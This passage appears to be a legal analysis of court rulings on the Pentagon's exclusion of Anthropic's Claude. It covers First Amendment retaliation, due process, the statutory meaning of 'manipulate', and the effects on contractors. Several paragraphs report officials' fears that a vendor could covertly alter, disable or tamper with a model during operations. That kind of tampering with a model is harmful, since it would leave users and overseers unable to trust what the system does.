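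Even if the order were lawful, it might not give the department a model it could trust. Michael objected that Anthropic's models were a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. The department would have more reason to worry about a model that the company had retrained under threat of prosecution.

### *Youngstown* and seizure without Congress

If the Act did not authorize a step, a president might try to take it on his own authority. Harry Truman did so in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that command of the armed forces does not include the power to take private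 property to keep factories running.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote an opinion that later courts have relied on more than Black's. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does, uncertain when it has said nothing, and weakest when he goes against its wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman's case was weak. The Defense Production Act of the time let the government take property, but the government considered the procedure too slow. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still allows the president to take over plants that refuse certain orders for the armed forces, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind.

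On Jackson's reasoning, a president who used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic fill the Pentagon's orders first would have a strong legal case. He would have a much weaker one if he seized the company's computers or copied its models without a statute authorizing it. An order to retrain Claude would fall somewhere between, because a court would first have to decide whether Congress had authorized it.

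*Youngstown* gives a firm less protection against losing customers. Anthropic argued that Trump had exceeded his powers by ordering every agency to stop using Claude, but Lin rejected that claim because the company had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She did rely on *Youngstown* for the point that a court can block officials from carrying out a president's unlawful order. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered to help, so no one had to establish which law Trump meant.

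### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled that Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252 all punished Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, the company had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

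Lin found much of her evidence in officials' own words. Hegseth opened his announcement by accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". The only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael finished one business day after Hegseth's announcement. In it, he complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the government's real fear, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed it.

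She identified an inconsistency in the government's position, but some of the evidence supports the government. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei published his refusal, and said that Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the term. Michael's memorandum also mentions the restrictive terms before it mentions the press. By then, however, newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks, so officials may have resented both the refusal and the publicity. If they had both motives, the government had to prove that the publicity made no difference, which it failed to do.

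Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, by calling the company a security threat and barring it from federal work without first explaining why or hearing its reply. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation. In a reply, the company could have told him that it has no access to a model after delivery. During the lawsuit, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version.

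She then found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open dispute over contract terms. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. Hegseth did not discuss any milder measures in his letters to Congress.

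Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and cancelled the designation, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) of the law firm Jones Walker told clients. She also refused the government's request to delay her injunction by a week.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department

On September 25, Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion under Section 4713. They relied on a few of the many verbs that the section uses to define a supply chain risk. They read the definition as met if someone could "manipulate" how a product is built or behaves and thereby "deny" the buyer something the product would otherwise do. Under that reading, Anthropic met the definition because it trains Claude to decline some tasks. Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company acts "with noble intentions", as Bot Mutiny quotes him, but he held that its motive does not matter.

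The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow and expensive inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Katsas dealt with the problem of subcontractors better than Lin did, although a department could make the same argument about almost any supplier whose product is widely used.

Katsas was less convincing about procedure. The department had claimed urgency and did not send its supporting evidence until March 19, after the exclusion. Anthropic replied, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority concluded that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had made its case and lost. But Hegseth had said publicly in February that "this decision is final", so he was unlikely to read the reply with an open mind.

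The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the danger Katsas described. He worried about future versions of Claude, which were months away, and the department had allowed 180 days to remove the current one, so it had time to hear Anthropic first. In August the same court had ruled that Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors, was entitled to notice before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company.

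On speech, the D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Katsas contrasted that refusal with the company's support for more regulation of AI, which he agreed the Constitution protects. The contrast does not refute Lin's finding, because she was concerned with Anthropic's public statements about its dispute with the department. Michael gave that publicity as one of his reasons.

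### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific words before it. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

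Henderson's reading is better than the majority's. The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and so presumably wanted a wider law. That change widens the range of people who may pose a risk, but it does not show that ordinary product design counts as manipulation. If ordinary design counted, every software company would be manipulating its product, and Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind support the opposite conclusion.

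### Why both rulings can stand

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| General verb at the end of the list | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier first | Not in the statute, but Lin held that the Constitution required it | Required unless the need is urgent |
| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
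| Why the department acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Exclusion upheld |

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252's narrower definition. The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, at least if the majority is right about "manipulate", because a company that openly limits its product can be "any person" without being "an adversary".

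The two courts' conclusions about the Constitution are harder to reconcile. Lin was also ruling on the social media posts and the ban on commercial dealings, which look far more like punishment than the exclusion does. But she found that the formal designation was retaliation too, and the department adopted it at about the same time as the exclusion and with much the same justification. The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California, so it could disagree with her without overturning her decision.

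As a result, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, so a military contractor may use Claude for unrelated civilian work. Most of the agencies that cut off access in February can no longer rely on Trump's order, although they can still choose another model for their own reasons.

### What the next firm can expect

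If other courts follow Lin, a firm can reject the department's terms, explain its reasons in public and keep its other customers. It may lose the contract, but the department cannot treat it as an enemy without evidence that it might commit sabotage. If they follow the D.C. Circuit, a firm that refuses an essential term may also lose its role in other contractors' military work, even if it has been honest.

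The D.C. Circuit's definition could also apply to firms that accept the department's terms. The majority's reading of "manipulate" does not distinguish Anthropic's training from OpenAI's classifiers, which can also block a request, so the department could exclude OpenAI too if the two had a dispute.

Contractors have noticed how much this leaves to the secretary. Four trade associations, including TechNet, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). In a brief that Lin quoted, trade associations described terminated contracts and a "compliance crisis" for companies whose products contained work done with Claude. One of the four, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had widened the range of conduct that counts as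 a risk. These groups represent suppliers, who want limits on the secretary's power, but the disruption they described had already happened.

A lawful exclusion may have some of the same effects as Hegseth's unlawful ban. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company with both military and civilian customers may find it cheaper to use one permitted model everywhere than to prove that Claude was never used in its military work.

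Civil-liberties groups also supported Anthropic. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined, backed the company before Lin. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology did the same in the D.C. Circuit. Lin cited 38 employees of AI companies who warned that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicizing their disputes with the department. Since most military AI contracts are secret, the public would then lose one of its few sources of information about their terms.

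On the government's side, Thayer agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, but he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier's conditions create for commanders. That uncertainty is a good reason to replace the supplier's product, but it does not explain why the department had to ban unrelated business with Anthropic. The government no longer defends that ban.

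The department could probably satisfy both courts next time by giving the firm notice, using Section 4713, citing only the refused term and not insulting the firm on social media. Lin's ruling would then give the firm little help, because most of her evidence of retaliation came from what officials wrote. The firm would need a court to adopt Henderson's reading of the statute.

Even a firm that expects to win its case must stay in business until the court rules. In April all three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel, including Henderson, signed the order that left the exclusion in place while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The ruling came more than five months later. Anthropic had enough civilian revenue to wait, but a start-up that depended on military work might have had to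 accept the department's terms.

### The rehearing petition

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and precedents.

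A majority of the court's active judges must agree to rehear a case, and they rarely do. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will in this case, because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a rehearing more likely than usual. Granting one would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the judges suspended it. If they refuse a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The petition was undecided when Morse wrote on November 20, and no order had become public by early December.
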